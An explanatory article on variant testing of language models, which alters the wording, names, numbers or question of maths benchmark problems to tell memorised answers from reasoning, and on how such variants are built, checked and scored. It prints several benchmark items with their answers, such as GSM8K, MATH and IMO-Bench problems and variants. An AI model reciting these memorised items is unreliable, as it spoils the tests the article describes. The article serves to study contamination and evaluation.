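# Testing language models with altered problems: what changes of wording, names, numbers and answer form show about memorisation and reasoning

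## What is a variant test, and what could it show?

A variant test is a way to find out how a language model arrives at its answers. The tester takes a published problem that the model can solve, called the original, and changes its surface details, which are details that the method of solution does not depend on, such as a name, a number or a phrasing. The tester then checks whether the model can still solve the altered version, called a variant. If accuracy falls, one possible reason is that the model had memorised the original instead of working out the answer. Most of these tests use mathematics, because a mathematical problem usually has one checkable answer and the tester can compute the new answer after changing the numbers.

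### Models, benchmarks and leaked problems

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word or word fragment well in a huge collection of writing, and then usually train it further on questions with good answers. The program can predict the answer to a sum by reproducing a solution from the training text or by doing the calculation. The training does not specify which, and the output can look the same either way.

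Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 4 × 2 × 12 / 16 = 6. About 7,500 problems are for training and the rest are for testing; *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) puts the test set at 1,319. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that shared a linguistic template or differed only superficially, because they wanted a good test score to show more than an ability to put new numbers into a familiar form.

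The MATH benchmark is harder. It has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The language models of the time solved between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Some of the problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose questions Hendrycks and colleagues place at the top level. Researchers also use recent AIME exams as separate benchmarks, though the 2024 and 2025 sets have only 30 problems each (*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025).

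A model can answer such a problem directly or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Early evidence on the value of these steps was mixed. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) to give GSM8K answers without steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose models could barely do MATH problems, found that writing steps first made the answers worse. Writing steps allows a model to calculate an answer in stages, but the steps don't prove that it did so, because a model can also reproduce a memorised solution line by line.

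A model may be reciting answers because public test problems tend to end up in its training data, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: benchmark files that developers scrape along with the rest of the web; blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems; question-and-answer sets for later training; and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Deleting the benchmark's own files would not be enough to keep MATH problems out of training data, since many of them are also on a public website for competition problems.

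Developers filter test problems out of their training data, but standard filters can miss altered versions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two NVIDIA models, describes a check of candidate training data against a list of benchmarks. The check found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Some were translations into Chinese, and some of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The developers removed these cases before training. Ordinary filters, which look for shared strings of words, would miss most of them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public, for items equivalent to test problems but worded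 differently. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the items they found. Those were programming problems, so the figure for mathematics may differ.

One of the Nemotron check's labels for contamination covers training problems that share only their method with the test problem and differ in surface details or numbers. By that standard, a variant in the training data can contaminate the original. It is debatable whether this should count as a leak, because a student who practised on such problems would be considered to have studied.

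### What a correct answer may rest on

Item recall means giving the remembered answer to a specific problem from the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, the largest with 344 million parameters, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With around 100 copies, accuracy on the test problems jumped to its maximum. The team then tested two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with new numbers in the same wording. On both, accuracy fell to practically zero, the level of models that had never seen the test set. These models had no mathematical ability, so their correct answers came almost entirely from recall. The results are therefore poor evidence of how much a large model relies on it.

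A solution template is a fixed sequence of steps that a model has learned from training examples and applies when it meets familiar cues. For example, a model might subtract whenever a problem says "fewer than" and double whenever it says "twice as many". This can work on problems the model has never seen, as long as they have the structure that the cues suggest.

Algorithmic reasoning means applying a procedure that gives the right result for any valid input, including names and values the model has never seen. For example, the long addition taught in schools works for numbers of any length.

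Item recall, templates and algorithms are points on a range. Item recall can depend on the exact text or on a rough resemblance. A template can have slots for the numbers only, or for the names too, and can respond to one phrasing or to fifty. With enough slots and branches, a template becomes hard to distinguish from an algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues found an effect in the middle of this range when they trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, using either exact copies or reworded equivalents. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half they had held back. Item recall cannot explain the gain on the held-back problems. Yet accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR problems rather than a general skill. The detective puzzles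 are a weak control, though, because the model scored close to chance on them before the training.

Addition is an example nearer the algorithmic end. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's Minerva model got over 80% of 10-digit additions right and over 20% of 18-digit ones. This is far more than a memorised table of sums could achieve. But if the model used the school method with the same small chance of error at each digit, 80% accuracy at ten digits would imply about 67% at eighteen. The steeper fall suggests that its procedure becomes less reliable as the numbers get longer.

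A single solution can also mix these kinds. Lewkowycz and colleagues noticed that Minerva's worked solutions relied on memorised facts, such as the values of square roots and trigonometric identities. Human mathematicians also rely on such facts, and this isn't considered a fault. The important question for a variant test is whether the model remembered the answer or the whole solution.

### One problem and four variants

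The table gives four variants of this problem: "Nora picked 12 apples. Sam picked 5 fewer apples than Nora. Lena picked twice as many apples as Sam. How many apples did Lena pick?" Sam picked 7, so Lena picked 14. For each variant, the table shows the output to expect from an idealised solver of each kind. The item recaller in the table matches problems by overall resemblance.

| Version | Correct answer | Item recall | Solution template | Algorithmic reasoning |
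|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reworded: Lena picked double what Sam did. Nora's 12 apples put her 5 ahead of Sam. What was Lena's total? | 14 | 14 | 14, or 34 if "ahead" sets off an addition | 14 |
| Names changed: Ravi picked 12 apples. Chloe picked 5 fewer apples than Ravi. Omar picked twice as many apples as Chloe. How many apples did Omar pick? | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
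| Numbers changed: as the original, but Nora picked 9 apples | 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Question changed: as the original, but ending "Who picked the most apples?" | Lena | 14 | 14, or "Lena" as the last person in the calculation | Lena |

A model that answers only by recall and needs the exact text to do so, like the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues, would have to guess on all four variants.

The "who" version needs one more step than the original, a comparison of 12, 7 and 14. A model following a template that ends by naming the last person whose total was computed would skip this step and still correctly answer Lena. Combining the two changes would make that answer wrong. If Nora picked 9 apples, then Sam has 4 and Lena 8, so Nora has the most.

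### What each kind of change can reveal

Rewording and renaming are answer-preserving changes, meaning the original answer is still correct afterwards. New numbers and a new question are normally answer-changing. This distinction doesn't depend on how much of the text changes. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the whole story of a GSM8K problem, turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, but keeps every figure, so the answer doesn't change. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known set of variants with new names and numbers, makes smaller edits to the text but usually needs a new answer each time.

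If a model relies on item recall, it should give the old answer even after a change that makes that answer wrong. In the renumbered apple problem, the old answer, 14, therefore suggests recall in a way that 7 or 9 does not. A tester who only counts right and wrong answers loses this information.

A model that relies on a problem's familiar wording will do worse when an answer-preserving change removes that wording, whether the wording triggered a stored answer or a template. But success after such a change does not rule out recall. The recaller in the table gets full marks on the reworded and renamed problems because the answer it remembers is still correct.

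Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both predictions in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They took three reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and a set of GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They kept only the problems that a model could solve without written reasoning, because recall is most plausible for these. Then they changed a single number in each problem, and separately reworded each problem with its numbers intact. On the English problems with a changed number, the largest model gave the old answer 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 20% of the time when it could write out its reasoning. On the reworded ones, it was right 81% and 99% of the time, respectively.

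These figures fall between those expected of a model that only recalls, which would return the old answer nearly every time, and one that only reasons, which would almost never return it. The rate of old answers overestimates recall, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the old answer was still correct in about a tenth of the edited problems. They infer that the models memorised some of the material and recomputed most of it, which seems fair for these models on these easy problems. The drop from 32% to 20% suggests that a model falls back on the old answer less often when it has room to calculate.

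These results cannot show whether the model recomputed the answer algorithmically. A flexible template, with slots for names and numbers and a tolerance for different phrasings, also passes both tests. When a number changes, the template puts the new number in the slot, so it doesn't return the old answer. It also handles changes of wording as long as it still detects its cues. Its output on every such variant is identical to an algorithm's, so further renaming and renumbering cannot distinguish the two.

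Applying a template and working from a problem's structure can give different answers when the cue words stay the same but the structure changes. Suppose the second sentence of the apple problem reads "Nora picked 5 fewer apples than Sam". Sam now has 17 apples and Lena 34. A template that subtracts at the word "fewer" gives 7 for Sam and 14 for Lena, and a model that recalled the original item would also answer 14. The old answer is therefore good evidence of item recall only if a misapplied template would have given a different one. A correct answer of 34 rules out this template, but not a larger one that also handles the reversed comparison. Tests of this kind can widen the set of inputs on which a model is known to work, but a finite number of them cannot show that it works on all inputs.

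### An early case: Minerva in 2022

The logic also assumes that a variant is as hard as its original, which an early test shows is difficult to arrange. Lewkowycz and colleagues made Minerva by training an existing Google model further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The largest version reached 50.3% on MATH when the team sampled many solutions per problem and took the most common answer. The best published result before it was 6.9%. Such a large jump could have come from memorisation, so the team searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version answered most confidently. They found none of them.

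They also ran a variant test on twenty MATH questions, chosen at random from those that the same version answered correctly by majority vote. They rewrote each question by hand in four ways and compared accuracy over 64 attempts before and after. In one question, Jenny doubles her number of free throws at every basketball practice and makes 48 at the fifth, so she made 3 at the first. A small change of framing replaced the free throws with three-pointers. A change of numbers had Jenny triple her score at each practice and reach 54 at the third, which makes the answer 6. A larger change of framing replaced her with Roger, a tennis player who serves aces, but kept the original numbers that determine the answer. The last version combined Roger with the new numbers.

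Accuracy showed no clear bias in favour of the original problems over those with the small reframing or new numbers, which Lewkowycz and colleagues took as a sign of minimal memorisation. Accuracy was somewhat lower with the larger reframing and the combined change. They did not treat this drop as obvious evidence of memorisation, because they had found it harder to control the difficulty of those versions.

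The example given by Lewkowycz and colleagues supports their point. Roger's story opens by mentioning that he practised ten times that week, a number that the solution doesn't use and that Jenny's story doesn't contain. The change of numbers had the opposite effect on difficulty, since working back from the third practice takes two divisions and working back from the fifth takes four. A model will also tend to do a little worse after any rewrite of questions chosen because it already solves them, whether or not it memorised them. On twenty questions, any of these effects could explain a modest decline, and Lewkowycz and colleagues presented the decline they found as a reason for further research.

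## How are variants made, checked and scored?

A test larger than the Minerva team's twenty questions needs hundreds or thousands of variants, each with a correct answer and roughly the same difficulty as its original. Testers make these by filling question templates with new values, or by having a language model or experts rewrite the problems. Each method tends to introduce its own faults, so it helps to know how a tester made the variants before interpreting a drop in scores.

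### Question templates

A question template is a problem with variables in place of its names or numbers. To write one, a tester chooses which details may vary, gives each a range of allowed values, adds conditions that keep the problem sensible, and works out a formula for the answer. The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies could become this template:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | {name} bakes {b} batches of {d} dozen cookies and shares them equally among {p} people. How many cookies does each person get? |
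| Ranges | name: any from a list of first names; b: 2 to 6; d: 1 to 3; p: 4 to 20 |
| Condition | p divides 12 × b × d without a remainder |
| Answer | 12 × b × d / p |

The tester first puts the original values into the formula. With b = 4, d = 2 and p = 16, it gives 96 / 16 = 6, which is the published answer. A program then draws new values at random. If it draws b = 5, d = 3 and p = 14, each person would get 180 / 14 cookies, or about 12.86, so the condition fails and the program draws again. With the same b and d but p = 12, the condition holds and the answer is 15. Of the 255 combinations the ranges allow, 91 meet the condition, including the original.

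Under this condition, the number of people can never be 7, 11, 13, 14, 17 or 19, because none of these divides 12 × b × d for any b and d in their ranges. The variants therefore contain only fairly easy divisions. Ten of the 90 new combinations still have the answer 6, so they can't be used to catch a model that repeats the old answer. A tester interested in recall would add a condition to exclude them.

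For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote templates for 100 GSM8K test questions and generated 50 variants from each. In one original question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. The template varies Sophie's name, the relative and all the numbers, but the four kinds of toy must still add up to the total.

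The ranges printed with this template start at 100 for the total and 85 for the answer. The original problem has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, so it falls outside its own template, and every variant has a larger total and a larger answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K, and the printed template may be a simplified illustration. But *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) compared the numbers in the variants with those in the originals and found the same shift across the whole set.

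Templates for harder problems came a little earlier. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) turned 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into small programs, a collection often called Functional MATH. In one original problem, the solver must find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that contains exactly two E's. In a string of n letters, the E's can occupy n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions, of which n − 1 are adjacent, so the probability that they touch is 2/n and the answer is (n − 2)/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. They kept the programs private and planned to publish three new sets of variants every quarter, so that a leaked set would soon be out of date.

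Writing templates by hand is slow, so for *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a language model pick out the variables in each GSM8K test question and write both the template and a function that computes the answer. Experts checked that the template and function used the same variables and that the function gave the published answer for the original values. The model then proposed a range for each variable, and people checked those too. They changed about 60% of the ranges and corrected 15% of the functions. A typical bad range allowed fractions for the number of "bolts", which has to be whole.

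### Rewriting by language models and by experts

A template leaves most of the sentences as they were, so a model can still recognise the wording. A language model can rewrite the whole story, but the tester then has less control over what changes. To make GSM-SEM, the set in which a problem about a plague becomes one about a rumour, Singh and colleagues prompted several models. In some prompts, they gave the model a problem with its answer and asked for a new question that leads to the same calculation. In others, they told it to keep every number and change the scenario.

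A program then rejected any candidate whose numbers differed from the original's. A language model judged quality and coherence, using criteria that Singh and colleagues had developed from two reviewers' labels on 70 variants. Another program removed candidates that shared too many words with the original or with each other. Finally, two people read the remaining variants and rated fewer than 3% of them below the quality threshold.

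The number check can miss a change that alters the answer. Suppose a model rewrites the apple problem so that Sam picked 5 more apples than Nora instead of 5 fewer. The numbers are still 12 and 5, so the program accepts the new version, but the answer is now 34 rather than 14. Only a judge or a reader who works through the problem would notice.

Experts can make deeper changes. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks that Google DeepMind built at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part contains 400 short-answer problems from past competitions. To make memorised solutions less useful, the team altered, or "robustified", the problems by hand or with language models. They paraphrased them, renamed points in geometry problems, changed numbers, added irrelevant information or restated the problem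 in a different mathematical form.

An example of the last kind starts from a problem in the 2017 Austrian olympiad. It asks for the maximum of x + y + z, where x, y and z are positive real numbers with

16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)².

The solution uses the identity (x + y)(x + z) = x(x + y + z) + yz. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so (x + y)²(x + z)² is at least 4xyz(x + y + z). The equation then gives 16 ≥ 4(x + y + z), and the maximum is 4.

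In the robustified version, a, b and c are the sides of a triangle with

a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b),

and the question is the maximum of a + b + c. The link is the substitution x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a, z = c + a − b. These three quantities are positive for any triangle. Also, x + y = 2b, x + z = 2a, and x + y + z = a + b + c. The new equation therefore becomes 32xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)², with 32 where the original had 16, and the same argument gives a maximum of 8. A model that saw through the disguise and recalled the old answer would say 4.

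The new version also takes more work, because a solver has to find the substitution. This is a standard trick in olympiad training, but the extra step would lower accuracy somewhat even among solvers who had never seen the Austrian problem. In another case, the team set a variable to 25 and added a set of random integers and a function that play no part in the solution. A drop in accuracy on IMO-Bench can therefore come from lost recall, extra steps or distraction.

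Luong and colleagues ran five models on both versions of the 400 problems, eight times each, and all five did worse on the robustified version. The drops were small, from 1.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 (24.8% to 23.0%) to 3.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (71.7% to 68.2%) and o4-mini (71.4% to 67.9%), and Grok 4 improved on number theory, from 78.3% to 80.9%. Luong and colleagues conclude that robustification makes the benchmark significantly more challenging. But some of the edits change the problems a lot, so such small drops suggest that little of these 2025 models' scores came from remembered answers. The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because they all faced the same 400 edits.

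### How variants go wrong

If a variant's answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure. Some of these errors come from the original benchmark. Qian and colleagues found seven GSM8K test problems with wrong published answers. Srivastava and colleagues found a MATH problem that asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2 but whose published answer is only 1, although −2 is also a solution. Some models gave exactly this incomplete answer, which Srivastava and colleagues considered worrying. The match suggests recall, but a careless solver could also arrive at 1 by dividing both sides by √(x + 2), which loses the solution −2.

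Other errors come from the template. Running the formula on the original values catches many of them, but it can miss a wrong formula that happens to give the right answer for those values. For the cookie problem, the wrong formula b + d passes because 4 + 2 = 6. Solving some of the generated variants independently can catch such errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random variants from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

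A variant can also be ambiguous or contradict itself. One MATH problem has a spinner with "four equal sections" labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another with five sections, and asks for the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. The Functional MATH program for this problem always writes "four equal sections", but as printed it can add several more numbers to the list of labels, and the answer formula counts them all. GPT-4 solved the original but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three variants, which it had been told to do when it didn't know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its success on the original was spurious. If the variants described a four-section spinner with seven labels, GPT-4 had a good reason not to answer. A person reading the finished text would probably have noticed the mismatch, which no test of the formula would have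 revealed.

Some ambiguities in the original problems matter only when a program grades the answer. Luong and colleagues therefore added "in degrees" to questions about angles. They also changed questions whose answers were hard to compare or easy to guess. One original asks for all integers m ≥ 2 with a certain property, and the answer is all odd numbers and all powers of 2. The new version asks how many such integers there are up to 2,000. The answer is 1,009 (999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2), which a model is unlikely to guess.

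Unintended difficulty is harder to detect because the variant is valid and its answer is correct. In a GSM8K problem, Davos buys 2 shirts at $30 each with a 40% discount and pays $36. The VarBench variant has 52 shirts at $13 with a 59% discount. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used the right method on both, but on the variant it calculated 59% of 676 as 401.24 rather than 398.84, so it answered $274.76 instead of $277.16. Anyone who counted only right and wrong answers might have attributed this failure to memorisation. The spinner program can also add difficulty by drawing labels of up to five digits, which leaves the solver with at least twenty products to check.

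Testers can detect such effects by reading the failed solutions and separating arithmetic slips from wrong methods, as Qian and colleagues did for this model. They can also compare the size of the numbers in the originals and variants, or let the model use a calculator. The most direct check would be to give both versions to people who have never seen the originals. If they are also less accurate on the variants, the variants are harder.

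The last common fault is in the grading. Many testers use a simple program, called a parser, to extract the final answer and compare it with the key. Srivastava and colleagues list correct answers that their parser rejected, including "9 choose 2" where the key had its numerical value, and a full sentence where the key had only "1". Singh and colleagues also found that rule-based extraction missed valid answers, so they added a language model as a second grader. Luong and colleagues used only a language model and compared its grades with those of human graders on 800 solutions. The model rejected 8 of 525 correct answers and accepted 1 of 275 wrong ones.

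An error rate this low hardly affects a comparison between originals and variants, and even a poor parser has a limited effect if it rejects correct answers to both equally often. A change that alters the form of the answer can bias the comparison. GSM8K answers are normally whole numbers, so if new values produce an answer such as 277.16, a parser that expects a whole number will reject correct answers and lower the score on the variants.

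### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the originals minus average accuracy on the variants, in percentage points. The relative drop divides this by accuracy on the originals. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of 522 problems from a university mathematics contest, the accuracy of the best of twenty models fell from 42% to 22% when a program altered the problems. That is an accuracy drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 48%.

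The two scores can rank models differently. On IMO-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 both lost a little under 2 points, but Claude started from 24.8% and Grok from 75.0%, so their relative drops were 7.3% and 2.5%. The relative drop helps show what share of a model's success depends on the original version, but it is unstable for weak models because a few problems can change it a lot.

Both scores are averages, so they can hide changes in opposite directions. Consistency is stricter: it is the share of originals for which the model solves every one of a fixed number of variants. A tester can also look only at the originals that the model solved and report the share of them that fail on at least one variant. Suppose a model attempts ten originals with three variants each:

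| Number of originals | Solved the original? | Variants solved (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 3 |
| 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | No | 3 |
| 1 | No | 0 |

The model solves 8 of 10 originals and 24 of 30 variants, which is 80% in both cases, so the accuracy drop is zero. Its consistency is 70%, because it solves all three variants for seven of the originals. Of the eight originals it solves, two (25%) have at least one variant that it fails, so it would be accurate to report either no drop or a 25% failure rate.

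Srivastava and colleagues report a "reasoning gap" for Functional MATH, which is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when it has to solve the original problem and all three variants to pass. The gap ranged from 58% to 80% across the models they tested. Unlike the difference between a model's accuracy on the originals and on the variants, it can never be negative, because a model gets no credit for solving every variant of a problem if it fails the original. A model that makes random mistakes will therefore have a reasoning gap even if the variants are no harder for it than the originals.

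### How large a drop can chance produce?

If a model gets 90% on 100 original problems, it would probably have scored slightly differently on another 100 of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, and here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A rough 95% range for the model's accuracy on problems of this kind is 84% to 96%.

Generating 50 variants of each original gives 5,000 questions. If they were independent, the standard error would shrink to 0.4 points, but variants of one original tend to succeed or fail together. Imagine that the model always solves 80% of problems of this kind and solves the other 20% half of the time, depending on the numbers. Its average is 90%. The variance of its success rate between problems is then 0.04, and the average variance within a problem is 0.05. With k variants of each of 100 originals, the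 standard error is

√((0.04 + 0.05/k) / 100).

This gives 3.0 points with one variant per original and 2.0 points with fifty. More variants would barely lower the figure further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of the 100 originals, and only adding more originals can reduce that.

Comparing variants with their own originals removes some of the uncertainty caused by the choice of problems, since a hard problem is hard in both versions. The score on the originals is still uncertain because each has only one set of numbers, which may happen to suit the model or not. In the imagined case, the drop has a standard error of about 2.3 points even with 50 variants of each original, so a drop of 4 points could plausibly be due to chance.

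A test that treats the score on the originals as exact hides this. In the same example, the average over the 50 sets of variants would have an apparent standard error of only 0.3 points, so a drop of one point would look highly significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues used such a test for GSM-Symbolic, and they grant in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a test that treats both scores as uncertain. When Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates, together with all their variants, they found significant changes for 8 of 20 models.

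Consistency falls as the number of variants grows, even when the solver is as good at the variants as at the originals. If a solver has a 90% chance of answering each original or variant correctly, independently each time, it gets all five variants of a problem right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Comparing that 59% with its 90% on the originals would wrongly suggest a loss of 31 points. To compare them fairly, the original should also be posed five times, with fresh attempts, and scored by how often all five answers are right.

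Real models do not fail independently on variants of the same problem. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) report that a small reasoning model, Light-R1-7B-DS, scored 78.6% on a set of competition problems and 75.8% on average over up to five variants of each, a drop of less than 3 points. When it had to solve every variant of a problem, it scored 54.9%. That score would be about 25% if the model had an independent 75.8% chance of solving each of five variants, and 75.8% if it always solved either all the variants of a problem or none. The actual score lies between these, so the model solves many problems reliably and others only for some numbers.

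The same reasoning applies to Functional MATH, where GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the originals and passed 541 problems. But 239 of those 541 had "variants" that were copies of the original, because Srivastava and colleagues had found nothing to vary. That leaves 1,060 solved originals with real variants, of which GPT-4 passed 302, or 28%. A model with a 66% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, regardless of the numbers, would pass three variants in a row about 29% of the time. The reasoning gap does not distinguish such a model from one that had memorised many of the answers.

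### Testing only solved problems

Many testers start with the problems that a model has already solved, since there seems to be little point in altering one it can't solve. This choice produces a drop in accuracy even when the alterations have no effect. For example, a model that solves each of 1,000 problems with probability 0.8 on each attempt will solve about 800 of them. If the tester keeps only those, the model's initial accuracy on them is 100%. When the tester poses the same 800 problems again, unchanged, the model solves about 640, so its measured accuracy falls to 80%.

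The model solved some of the 800 problems by chance, so on a second attempt it would solve only about 640 of them. It also failed some of the 200 that the tester discarded by chance, and would now solve about 160 of those. The total is again about 800, so the model's overall accuracy hasn't changed.

The effect is smaller when a model solves most problems either almost always or almost never. A model that always solves 80 of 100 problems, and solves each of the other 20 half the time, would solve about 90 on the first attempt. On a second attempt at those 90, it would solve about 85, a false drop of 5.6 points. That is still larger than any of the overall drops on IMO-Bench.

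Some models return the same answer every time they receive the same text, because their operators have set them to choose the most likely continuation at each step. Repeating the originals then gives 100% again, but the score can still fall on variants. The model may have solved an original only because its wording or numbers happened to suit it, and a harmless edit can remove that advantage. The decline is then real, but it shows sensitivity to details rather than memory of the original.

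A tester can avoid the false drop by altering all the problems, both solved and unsolved. If that is impractical, a fair alternative is to select problems using one attempt and measure accuracy on a new attempt. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the two attempts can use slightly different versions of each problem.

Selecting variants by difficulty has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues use an adjustable filter to remove variants that three other models all solved, because these may be too easy or too close to the original. At the strictest setting, the filter removes all of them, leaving only variants that at least one of the three models got wrong. The average relative drop at this setting reached about 28% on variants that combined a new story with changes from an earlier set, such as new numbers. At a medium setting, the drop on the same kinds of variant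 was between 7% and 17% for most of the 14 models tested. The three models used for filtering were not among the 14, but a model is more likely to fail a problem that another model has failed. Singh and colleagues also report results with the filter switched off, which better show the effect of the rewriting itself.

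## Does rewording a problem change whether a model solves it?

Rewording a single problem can greatly raise or lower a model's chance of solving it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase GSM8K problems and attempt each version 40 times. One paraphrase raised its success rate on a problem from 5% to 100%. Overall, 11.7% of the paraphrases raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points and 13% lowered it by more than 25.

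Random variation between attempts explains few of these changes. Even on a problem that a model solves half the time, where such variation is greatest, the success rates of two sets of 40 attempts would differ by more than 25 percentage points only about 2% of the time. Some of the paraphrases may have altered the problem's meaning, which would explain some of the remaining changes.

Rewording causes large gains and losses on individual problems, but these nearly cancel, so average accuracy changes little. To detect both, a test has to include problems the model originally solved and problems it failed.

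Zhou and colleagues used this variation between wordings to improve results. They divided GPT-3.5's 40 attempts among eight paraphrases and took the most common answer, which gave 79.3% accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 76.3% with all 40 attempts on the original wording and 72.2% with all 40 on a single paraphrase. GPT-4, which they tested on 100 problems with worked examples in the prompt, scored 98% with or without the paraphrases.

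### Paraphrases and the average score

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tests whether rewording lowers accuracy on average, using 65 problems from MATH and 65 from a public website for competition problems. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two variants of every problem, 520 in all, and the team checked and corrected them by hand. Each variant has a new story and new phrasing but keeps the numbers and the answer. The variants also rename the people and the unknowns, so the test does not isolate wording completely.

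Of the 34 models, 28 did worse on the variants and six did better, with an average drop of 2.5 points. The largest drop was 11.5 points, for a version of OpenMath-Nemotron with 1.5 billion parameters (75.4% to 63.8%). GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference of one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. With only 130 originals, few of the drops would be convincing on their own. The agreement among 28 models is better evidence, though a few flawed variants could have lowered most of their scores.

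One published example does have a flaw. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. This gives

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

so x = 5. In the variant, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4y more first editions or if he gave her y signed copies. But a gift of signed copies doesn't give Alice any more first editions. Read literally, the right-hand side is 16/(12 − y), and the answer is 8 instead of 5.

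Kirtane and colleagues used this problem to choose the kind of rewording for the whole test, picking the one on which the top models did worst. GPT-4o solved the original in all five attempts but the book variant in only one. Some of the four failures may have been correct readings of the text.

When the problems were reworded, average accuracy across the 34 models fell by 1.4 points on the MATH problems and by 3.5 points on the others, which were much harder for most of the models. If the models had relied on memory of the published wording, the drop should have been larger on the MATH problems, because they come from the better-known benchmark. The other problems are also public, so this doesn't rule out recall, but it suggests that rewording lowers accuracy most on problems that are already hard for a model.

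Paraphrases also lower scores outside mathematics. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, reading and common sense. They tested 34 models, mostly from 2024, which had to choose one of four options without writing any reasoning.

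Across the six wordings, the average model changed its answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original wording still worked well for comparing them. Letting the models reason first and taking the most common of five answers typically raised accuracy by less than 3% and made their answers about 7% less consistent.

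Some of these paraphrases may have changed the task. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment, but in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, a model must choose which of four continuations best follows a passage. If GPT-4o mini added its own ending to the passage, the correct continuation may no longer fit.

### Changing the whole story

A paraphrase usually keeps the story, so a model might still recognise the problem. GSM-SEM removes more of the cues that a model could recognise. Singh and colleagues generated 1,000 rewrites of 100 GSM8K problems, and 685 passed all the quality checks, including human review. They compared these with plain paraphrases of the same 100 problems, using 14 model configurations, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

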